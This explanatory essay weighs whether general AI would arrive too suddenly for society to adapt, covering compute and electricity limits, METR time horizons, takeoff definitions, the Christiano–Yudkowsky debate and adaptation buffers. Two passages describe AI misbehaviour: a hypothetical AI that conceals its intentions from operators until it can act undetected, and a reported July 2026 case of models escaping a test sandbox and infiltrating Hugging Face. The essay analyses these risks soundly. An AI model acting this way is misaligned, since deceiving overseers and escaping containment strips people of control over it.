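# Would general AI leave people time to adapt, and do limits on computing and electricity put it off?

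## General AI, computing power and electricity: what is in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Definitions differ, and some include physical work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies are trying to build it with large models that run on specialized chips in data centers, which use a lot of electricity. People who accept these facts still disagree about how much warning the world will get.

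One view is that general AI could arrive so suddenly, and change society so fast, that people, institutions and laws could not respond in time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that "no one is prepared" for the consequences if machine intelligence keeps rising rapidly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. He expects AI companies to slow down voluntarily. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The magazine calls that timing an outlier. Most people who worry about such extreme risks expect them in a few years.

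The contrary view is that general AI or its effects will be delayed because AI depends on chips, data centers and electricity, whose supply can grow only as fast as people can build factories and data centers and connect them to the grid. The strong form of this view is that general AI is further off, because the models that would reach it need more hardware than anyone has. The weaker form, which can be right even if the strong form is wrong, is that general AI may come soon but its effects will build up gradually, because there will not be enough chips and electricity to run it everywhere.

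### Four separate questions

Much of the argument is confused because people are answering different questions. One is when general AI will arrive. Another is how fast AI will improve afterwards, and the period of rapid change is usually called takeoff. A third is how fast the use of AI will spread, called diffusion, which depends on what people and organizations do with it. A fourth is how long people need to adapt, meaning to make the changes in society that reduce the harm from an AI capability once it exists and spreads. The adaptation time is how long they have, from the first sign of a capability until it is widely available or does serious harm. In these terms, people who fear a sudden arrival are claiming that adapting will take longer than the adaptation time.

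Suppose a company finishes a general AI in 2028, but each copy needs so many chips that the company can run only a thousand. General AI has arrived early but spreads slowly. A thousand copies cannot replace millions of office workers, so the labor market has years to adjust. However, a thief who steals the model may need only a handful of copies to break into a power grid's control systems, in which case the slow spread gives the grid's operators no extra time. Knowing the arrival date is also not enough to predict how fast AI would improve afterward, since the thousand copies might design a better successor within months or might have to wait for more chips.

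The RAND Corporation study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. It attributes much of the apparent disagreement among forecasters to differences in what they are forecasting. Substantial disagreement remains, however, and people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

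### Training, inference and electricity

A language model consists mainly of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the computation that sets them. The training program feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the real one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. In later stages, the model attempts tasks and the program reinforces whatever led to success, a method called reinforcement learning. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model. The parameters stay fixed, and the model produces its answer one token at a time.

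Computing power, or compute, is measured in two easily confused units. FLOP, for floating-point operations, is the total number of elementary calculations, such as additions and multiplications, that a job takes. FLOP per second is the rate at which a chip performs them. If 100,000 chips each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, together they perform 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. Over 100 days that comes to nearly 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, assuming no chip sits idle, though in practice many do.

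Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of text, and inference about two. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP to write one token. The compute used to train it could produce 30 trillion tokens. A company with enough chips to train a model can therefore usually run a great many copies of it. This advantage shrinks if each copy has to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

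Electricity is also measured as both a rate and a total. Power is the rate at which a data center draws electricity, in watts or, for the largest sites, gigawatts (billions of watts). Energy is the total it uses over time, in watt-hours. A data center that draws one gigawatt around the clock uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours (trillion watt-hours) a year. AI companies often describe hardware deals by their power. Nvidia, the chip designer, has a 10-gigawatt supply agreement with OpenAI (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). Running that much hardware continuously would take about 88 terawatt-hours a year. A region may generate plenty of energy over a year and still lack the power for another data center when demand peaks, such as on a hot August afternoon.

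Companies buy hardware on this scale because more compute has led to more capable models, and the improvement has been regular enough to plan around. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, which is higher when the model predicts text less well. Every tenfold increase in training compute lowered the loss by about 11 percent, as long as the model and its training data grew to match. A drop of this size matters because predicting the next line of a computer program or a mathematical argument well requires some grasp of how programs and arguments work, and models picked up such abilities as their loss fell.

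A scaling law of this kind relates compute to how well a model predicts. It does not show how much compute general AI would need, and it leaves out improvements in method, which let developers get more from the same chips. The research group Epoch AI found signs of such an improvement in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Progress had sped up on three of four measures, and the best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Developers of reasoning models use more reinforcement learning in training and more compute at inference, when the model works through a problem in writing. The three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth, a set of coding problems that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

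### What AI can do in December 2026

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

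A single result, however famous, does not show how capable AI is across ordinary work. The most widely quoted general measure is the time horizon, from the nonprofit METR: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the probability of success on a task of length *t* is

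*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>),

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer and *h* is the time horizon. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half.

The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work alone. A model usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

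The paper that introduced the measure (Ziegler, Barnes and Chan, 2025) reported a horizon of around 50 minutes for the best models, with a doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon grows by a factor of a little over three in a year at the earlier rate and ten at the later one.

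METR needed the new tasks because the old set was no longer hard enough. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the earlier set that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician William Fithian (2026), reanalyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This mostly discounts the early part of the trend, because above 30 minutes, where the leading models have been since 2025, multiplying task length by the same factor does add roughly the same amount of difficulty.

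The bigger reservation is that the models did worse on work that calls for judgment, which METR's update also included. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

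Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's benchmark with records of AI use inside the companies. Naam calculates that, at a success rate of 80 percent, AI handles research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long. This is partly because METR's professionals start each task without knowing the project, much like a new hire, and an expert who already knows it might finish up to ten times faster. The gap is also smaller at a success rate of 50 percent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore somewhere around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27, and unfamiliarity with the project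 could account for most of that difference. Naam is right that METR's 27 hours should not be equated with over three days of an experienced employee's work. But the growth is real. OpenAI's agents completed 35 percent of tasks of four to eight hours in October, compared with 23 percent of tasks half as long in March.

### Three definitions and Huang's announcement

Whether general AI is near, or already here, depends a good deal on which definition one picks.

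General AI can be defined by cognitive ability, as AI that matches or surpasses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes this widely cited wording. Sarma and colleagues prefer to define it by economic work, as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. This definition is harder to meet, because most paid work involves other people, unclear goals and knowledge that nobody has written down. Definitions that include physical work also require robots.

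Forecast dates can differ by decades depending on the milestone. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Progress since then has made both dates look late. Full automation also requires employers to put the machines to work, so the later date reflects how quickly respondents expected the technology to spread. The need for robots does not explain the gap, because "every task" already includes physical ones. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimate in 2025 put general AI about five years away, even for versions of the question with a robotics test.

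Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X on September 6, 2026, that "AGI has arrived". He was congratulating OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, a model released three days earlier, and did not define AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* recounts that the AI critic Gary Marcus objected to the lack of a definition. Huang also had money at stake, because Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. The Next Web notes that none of this makes his claim false.

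In March, Huang defined general AI as AI that can create a $1 billion company. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that this remains "a hypothetical" until one person with a model, or an AI agent alone, builds such a business. The test is also strange, because very few well-educated adults could pass it, and an AI that got lucky with one product could pass it while being unable to do most office jobs.

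Huang has the best case on the cognitive definition, though the evidence is mixed. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, published two scores for Astra. The model scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts, and 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard one. ARC Prize said it was not claiming AGI. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", and described three hours of "babysitting" a model while it moved some playlists from iTunes to Spotify. That model was the older GPT-5.6, so the anecdote is weak evidence about Astra. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have drawn up a ten-point list of what a well-educated adult can do, which includes writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay. Forrester complains, with some justification, that several of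 the points look more like superintelligence than AGI.

Huang's claim has less support under the economic definition. In October, a month after the announcement, OpenAI's agents were still failing at more than half of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks, and they succeeded only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. The benchmarks in OpenAI's launch posts covered mathematics, puzzles and work at a computer terminal, so they gave no evidence about physical work by robots.

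## What counts as a sudden arrival

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or from small to very large effects on the world. The two need not coincide. Tom Davidson, who studied the subject for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, distinguishes between a takeoff of capabilities and a takeoff of impact in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). If regulators kept very capable AI out of most workplaces for decades, capabilities would take off quickly and impact slowly. Impact could also take off faster than capabilities, because companies may adopt better AI with less delay. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation prevents almost all economic effects of AI until an AI takes power by force.

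People who call a takeoff sudden may mean that it is short, that it contains a jump, or that outsiders fail to see it coming. These properties are independent. If some measure of AI ability doubled every week, it would rise about 8,000-fold in three months without a jump. A takeoff lasting thirty years could include a jump that made a whole profession unnecessary within a week. Even slow, steady progress will surprise people who hear nothing about it until the end.

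### Good's explosion and Bostrom's three speeds

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a fast takeoff in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He favored building one, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on its early construction.

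Good's argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly. Each improvement may be harder to make than the last. If one redesign raises ability by 10 points and every later one adds half as much as the one before it, the total gain never reaches 20. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, therefore treats the returns from using gains in ability to make further improvements as the main open question. If those returns are poor, the process stalls. If they are moderate, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. An explosion requires high returns and short delays, so that the AI can improve itself without waiting for someone to build a chip factory.

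The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by their length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His clock starts at human-level machine intelligence and stops at machines that are radically superintelligent. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff the least likely. He reasoned from a simple equation:

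rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Effort would rise once human-level AI attracted more money. It would rise faster after what Bostrom calls the crossover, when the AI itself contributes most of the effort. Recalcitrance might fall at the same time, for example because a human-level AI could quickly read and learn from the whole internet.

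The guide finds this unconvincing and asks why an AI that reads so fast would not have read most of the internet before it reached human level. That objection has held up well. Developers trained language models on trillions of tokens of text while the models were still far below human level at most work, so this gain can no longer cause a jump. The crossover also takes more than a useful tool. In the guide's example, Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use. If employees spend half a percent of their working time searching, Google saves only 0.05 percent of their time, and its next improvement comes hardly any sooner.

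Bostrom's boundaries are hard to apply because they depend on when AI reaches human-level intelligence, and no single moment marks that. One could date it to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, or say that models have not reached it yet because they still do poorly at work that calls for judgment.

### Christiano's test, in numbers

Paul Christiano proposed a test in 2018 that avoids this difficulty by looking only at economic output. Under this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, lists the test beside Bostrom's definitions. Christiano expects a slow takeoff but gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

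World output has recently grown by about 3 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. Davidson notes that world growth last averaged more than 5 percent over five years in 1974, and he expects people to be struggling to keep up with events by the time growth reaches 20 percent. Christiano's slow takeoff would reach about that rate before output begins to double in a single year.

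The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model of what this would feel like. It assumes that AI can replace people in any work, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. In the table, human output stays at 1.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
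| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and would fully double if human output also grew at its ordinary rate. It doubles again in the fifth year alone, so by Christiano's test this is a slow takeoff. Yet AI's share of output rises from a tenth in year 2 to three quarters in year 5, and the 7 percent growth in year 2 could be mistaken for an exceptional boom. The classification is also sensitive to how fast AI output grows. If it quadrupled every year, total output would rise by only about two thirds in the four years before its first one-year doubling, even with ordinary human growth, and the takeoff would count as fast.

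History gives some support for expecting a slow takeoff. Davidson finds that between 1100 and 1913, each doubling of world output took between a little over a third and a half as long as the one before, and that the changes since then have been smaller. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense requires the doubling time to shrink by a factor of about four or more from one doubling to the next. AI Impacts found that this may have happened around the beginning of agriculture, though estimates of world output for that period are mostly guesswork. Davidson's best guess is that the doubling time will shrink by a factor of three or four in a couple of the coming steps, and he gives a more than eightfold drop in one step a chance of over 20 percent.

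The word "slow" is confusing here. Christiano has argued that a slow takeoff means faster progress, because useful AI arrives before the most powerful AI and speeds up its development. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replies that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect a later date for the large effects. Both can be right, since Christiano is comparing two paths to the same powerful AI and Yudkowsky is comparing what two camps forecast. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* warns that outsiders will hear "slow" as "a long way off", and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

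### Davidson's measure

World output is a late indicator. Davidson warns that economic signs may appear only long after AI has become dangerous, and that output may stop tracking AI's abilities altogether. Output also depends on physical inputs, such as the materials and machines needed to build a house, however much thinking goes into it. In his growth model, unlimited cognitive labor raises output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of physical capital stay the same.

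He therefore prefers to measure the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, so an hour of a surgeon's planning counts more than an hour of a clerk's filing. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable, that an organization that made it a priority could adjust its work within a year, and that there is enough compute to run AI in place of everyone who does the task. For example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones.

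In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson estimates how long this period would last, assuming that general AI arrives by 2100. He gives about a 10 percent chance that it lasts less than three months, 25 percent less than a year, 50 percent less than three years and 80 percent less than ten. The same forecast gives a slower takeoff if he counts only the tasks involved in AI research. The chance of a takeoff in under a year then drops from 25 to 10 percent, and in under three years from 50 to 30. This is because he expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would already be doing more than a fifth of the research, so the period measured across the whole economy would start when progress was already speeding up.

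However, nobody can yet measure the share of tasks directly, as Davidson acknowledges. OpenAI's figures on the research tasks its agents complete cover only one company and one kind of work, and they do not weight tasks by pay.

### The case for a jump

Yudkowsky has argued for a sudden takeoff since 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson, and has long cited the difference between chimpanzees and humans as evidence. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase came with language, mathematics and eventually spacecraft. Natural selection had favored human ancestors who were good at chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains were general enough to design nuclear plants. Yudkowsky infers that a small change to a mind can produce many abilities at once. If so,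 an AI that lacks one crucial ingredient might look unimpressive until the day its developers add it.

Small differences can also have large effects through feedback. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in a reactor produces an average of *k* new neutrons by splitting atoms. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1, so raising *k* from 0.999 to 1.001 turns a shrinking reaction into a growing one. Fermi's reactor ran at 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. AI research might have a similar threshold, below which an AI's improvements to itself die away and above which they compound.

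The reactor is better evidence for speed than for a jump, because the neutron level climbed smoothly the whole time. The growth rate changed at the threshold, and it depended heavily on delays. About 0.6 percent of neutrons emerge late, and these held the doubling time at two minutes. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that has to wait weeks for each experiment would improve far more slowly than one that does not, even if both are past the threshold.

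Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that a technology's forerunners must have had a sizable share of its impact. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 percent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He thinks law and bureaucracy would further limit the impact of AI's forerunners. A company with the technology for a true self-driving car might wait years for permission to sell it, but an AI capable of destroying the world would not need permission. He therefore expects world output to stay on its usual trend until the world abruptly ends.

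### Christiano's reply

Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at technology. Skill at science would have helped a chimpanzee little, so easy changes that would have greatly improved it could go unmade for millions of years. AI companies want their systems to be useful, so they will make such changes as soon as they find them. The Astral Codex Ten account compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. Setting one up could take the company from selling almost nothing to selling millions of units overnight, but companies that care about profit do not go long without one.

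Christiano argues that if someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, half that sum would probably have bought a weaker AI six months earlier that could still transform the world, and investors would have wanted the profits. Similarly, an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is great at it. Christiano imagines AI doubling the speed of the whole field, doubling it again six months later, and then again after three months. When AI's contribution overtook that of human researchers, its impact would take something like a year to double, rather than weeks. Progress would become very fast, but it would start at a pace that people could observe.

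Yudkowsky thinks this assumes that everyone knows which line of research leads to general AI and has already invested in it. The first atomic pile was a small, odd project compared with the rest of military research, and the first dangerous AI might be equally odd. Christiano agrees that leaps happen in neglected fields. He thinks AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, succeeded because a large laboratory entered a field where single programmers had been setting the records. He doesn't expect a comparable leap in an industry that has invested trillions of dollars.

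He also concedes that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI for AI research and then one day changed their minds. The smooth progress he predicts comes from people putting each weaker system to work as soon as they have it, not from anything in the nature of intelligence. This makes the chimpanzee example less decisive for both men. It shows that a small change can unlock many abilities, but whether AI developers will meet such a change all at once depends on how thoroughly they have searched beforehand.

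### The record from 2023 to 2026

So far Christiano has been closer to right than Yudkowsky about whether progress would be continuous. When they talked in September 2021, OpenAI had just shown Codex, an early coding assistant. Christiano said it was not yet useful and expected such tools to improve steadily until they greatly sped up programming. They did, in stages that anyone could follow. METR's time horizon has also risen fairly regularly. The rise has become steeper, but Christiano expected acceleration, and there has been no leap from useless to transformative. He also estimated that the world spent around $10 billion a year on AI research in 2021, and he expected a huge increase before anything like general AI. In February 2026 Nvidia alone invested three times that 2021 total in OpenAI. The leading companies are all pursuing similar large models, and no unusual prototype from a neglected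 line of research has overtaken them.

Yudkowsky deserves less credit for the same events, because his view was compatible with almost anything happening before the end. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two.

Christiano underestimated the pace, however. He suggested that Codex might quickly earn up to $10 million a year and then double annually, which comes to at most $320 million a year after five years. Sales of coding assistants are now far higher. He and Yudkowsky also forecast whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top high-school students, by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8 percent chance and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent, according to Christiano's February 2022 summary, which is quoted in Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on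 any International Math Olympiad*. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* recounts how both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This favors Yudkowsky only modestly, since he also thought it unlikely.

World output has so far followed Yudkowsky's expectations. Despite AI's achievements in mathematics, there is no sign of anything close to 19 percent annual growth, the rate that would double output in four years. If general AI arrives within the next few years, there may not be time for a four-year doubling beforehand. The takeoff would then count as fast by Christiano's test even if each model had been only slightly better than the last. Christiano recognized this possibility in 2021, when he said that his prediction would have been wrong if AI had utterly transformed the world by 2025. The disaster that he now thinks has a reasonable chance of happening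 within six months would also come before any such doubling.

Christiano's account of how the technology develops therefore fits these years better than Yudkowsky's, though Yudkowsky's fits better on how little effect would show in the economy. They disagree most deeply about what happens once AI does most of the research on AI, and no company has announced that it has reached that point.

### Smooth inside the company, sudden outside

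All these definitions are hard to apply when the public cannot use a company's best model. OpenAI's Olympiad result is a small example. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reproduces the announcement by Alexander Wei, a researcher at the company, who presented the result as the latest in a regular series. Models had progressed from problems that take top human solvers about 0.1 minutes to ones that take 1, then 10, then 100. To people inside the company, the medal was one more step of the same size. But the model was unreleased and was not the forthcoming GPT-5, as *OpenAI’s gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* points out. Outsiders could judge only from the released models. In the discussion on Manifold, one trader dismissed OpenAI's o3 as hopeless at Olympiad problems and looked to AlphaProof, a specialized Google DeepMind system, for a gold medal. OpenAI said it had used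 only general-purpose techniques for its result.

How suddenly a company's models seem to improve depends partly on how often it releases them. Suppose that the time horizon of its best model doubles smoothly every 3.6 months, the rate that METR found in November 2026. If the company releases a model every three months, each one handles tasks 1.8 times as long as the last. If it releases one a year, customers see a tenfold jump. In 2021, Christiano predicted that usefulness would rise smoothly, with steps whose size depended on arbitrary decisions about when to release something.

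Bostrom measures progress by the best machine in existence, so a takeoff could be well under way before the public had heard of it. Davidson's measure also covers unreleased models, at least in principle, but outsiders would lack the information to calculate it. Christiano's test depends on how much AI is used. It would still work fairly well if the company sold every version, because output would rise in steps. But if the company kept its best models for its own research, output would stay on trend until it used them widely, and the takeoff would count as fast even though the technology had never jumped.

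The argument that weaker systems will transform the world first has a weakness, because it assumes companies will sell those systems. Competition gives them a strong reason to. OpenAI announced its Olympiad result right after the closing ceremony and Google DeepMind followed the next Monday, so neither could have gained much by withholding a model for a year. But the incentive to sell weakens as AI gets better at AI research. Chips that serve customers cannot run experiments at the same time, and a company may decide that a model that speeds up its research is worth more used internally than sold.

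Companies decide what to release and when, and they can reduce the surprise by letting outsiders examine what they have not released, as Anthropic did when it gave METR access to internal data in 2026. Yudkowsky worries about a change that would surprise even the company. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of the meaning of its actions would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, because its operators might catch it. Once it was certain it could hide everything, it could act. Its behavior would then change suddenly, even if its ability to conceal had grown smoothly.

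## The argument that people would not have time to adapt

A fast takeoff is dangerous only if people respond more slowly than AI changes. The argument that they would has five premises:

1. AI capabilities could rise very fast.
2. Some of them do serious harm unless society has adjusted to them.
3. Adjusting takes some minimum time.
4. People cannot do all of the adjusting beforehand.
5. Nobody can slow AI down, or speed up the response, by enough to make up the difference.

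If all five premises are true, some serious harm will come before the protection against it. One such harm is enough, so the argument could be right even if people adapt well to most of what AI does. The first premise depends on the disputes over takeoff, and METR's doubling time of 3.6 months supports it at least for software. The other four are about people and institutions.

The fifth is the most demanding, because it has to rule out two remedies at once. Let *W* be the adaptation time, counted from the first sign of a capability, and let *R* be the time the response takes. People are too late if *R* is greater than *W*. If they can delay the capability by *D* and do the work *s* times as fast, they are too late only if

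*R*/*s* > *W* + *D*.

Suppose it takes three years to secure a country's water utilities against hackers who use AI, and the hackers get the AI they need one year after the first sign of it. Delaying the hackers by a year would still leave the utilities exposed for a year, and so would doing the work one and a half times as fast. Doing both would secure the utilities by the time the hackers get the AI.

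### Adaptation and the time available for it

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish adaptation from restrictions on AI itself by dividing the path to harm into five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, that use does some initial harm, and the harm has wider consequences. Restrictions act on the first two stages, and adaptation acts on the other three. A company restricts AI, for example, when it declines to build a dangerous system or releases one to a few customers first.

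A criminal might use AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to get at secret files. The manufacturer can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' contact details, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. Defense means making the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by training staff to spot such emails and letting very few people open the most sensitive files. Remedy means limiting the damage if the theft succeeds. For example, if the company keeps some false documents on its servers, a foreign government that buys the stolen files cannot trust them.

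In the same framework, resilience is the capacity to adapt. A resilient society keeps finding and assessing new risks, choosing and carrying out responses, and checking whether they work. A bank that no longer accepts a customer's voice as proof of identity has adapted to AI voice cloning. It is resilient if it can also notice the next kind of fraud early and change its procedures within a week.

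Bernardi and colleagues do not think that restricting AI itself will be enough, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Twenty-nine organizations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3 by 2024.

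Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, builds on the same trend in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A dangerous ability appears first in a few expensive models and later in cheap ones that anyone can run. Toner calls the time in between an adaptation buffer, when people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. To lengthen the buffer, companies can keep new models private for longer, which delays its end, or researchers can forecast a dangerous ability earlier, which brings forward its start. For instance, some companies run trials to measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

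She rejects trying to keep such abilities out of the wrong hands forever. She compares this to an imaginary world in which making a nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

People can have little time to adapt before openly available models catch up with the best ones. Toner wrote that this lag was months or years. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

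Some harms leave people no time to adapt. Toner's proposal concerns people who misuse AI, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI that escapes its developers' control. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a confined test environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. This harm came from the developer's own test, so it didn't depend on the ability becoming cheap.

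### Whether unprepared societies suffer serious harm

The best support for the second premise comes from computer security. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, and expects AI agents to be able to reach all but the most secure infrastructure. Even without AI, attackers working for states have cut off electricity in Ukrainian cities. Bernardi and colleagues worry that AI could give the same ability to terrorist groups, which have less to fear from retaliation than governments do. They add that some damage is hard to reverse. If AI quickly put many people out of work, the resulting political instability could be harder to deal with than the initial job losses would have been.

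However, a capability alone is not enough to cause harm. A terrorist with instructions for making a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and the police and suppliers can interfere at each step. Bernardi and colleagues do not say how likely their examples are, and in 2024 they judged that the effects of AI safeguard failures had been relatively limited so far. Several technology leaders who advise the Trump administration consider the current fears overblown, according to Kalley Huang and Mike Isaac in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*.

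This objection is much stronger for biology than for software. A hacker's AI can find a flaw, write the attack and carry it out through the same internet connection, with few physical steps where anyone could stop it. The July incident also showed that AI can break into another company without a human attacker. That makes the premise plausible for cyberattacks, though the incident was far from a catastrophe.

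### A century of change in a decade

The best-known illustration of the third premise comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They imagine that all the discoveries, inventions and political changes of 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. People would have walked on the moon by mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War would have lasted about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

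MacAskill and Moorhouse worry because technological progress would speed up but people would not. If everything sped up equally, events would happen faster but lead to the same outcome. For someone living through it, the effect would be like a century of new technology arriving at its usual pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

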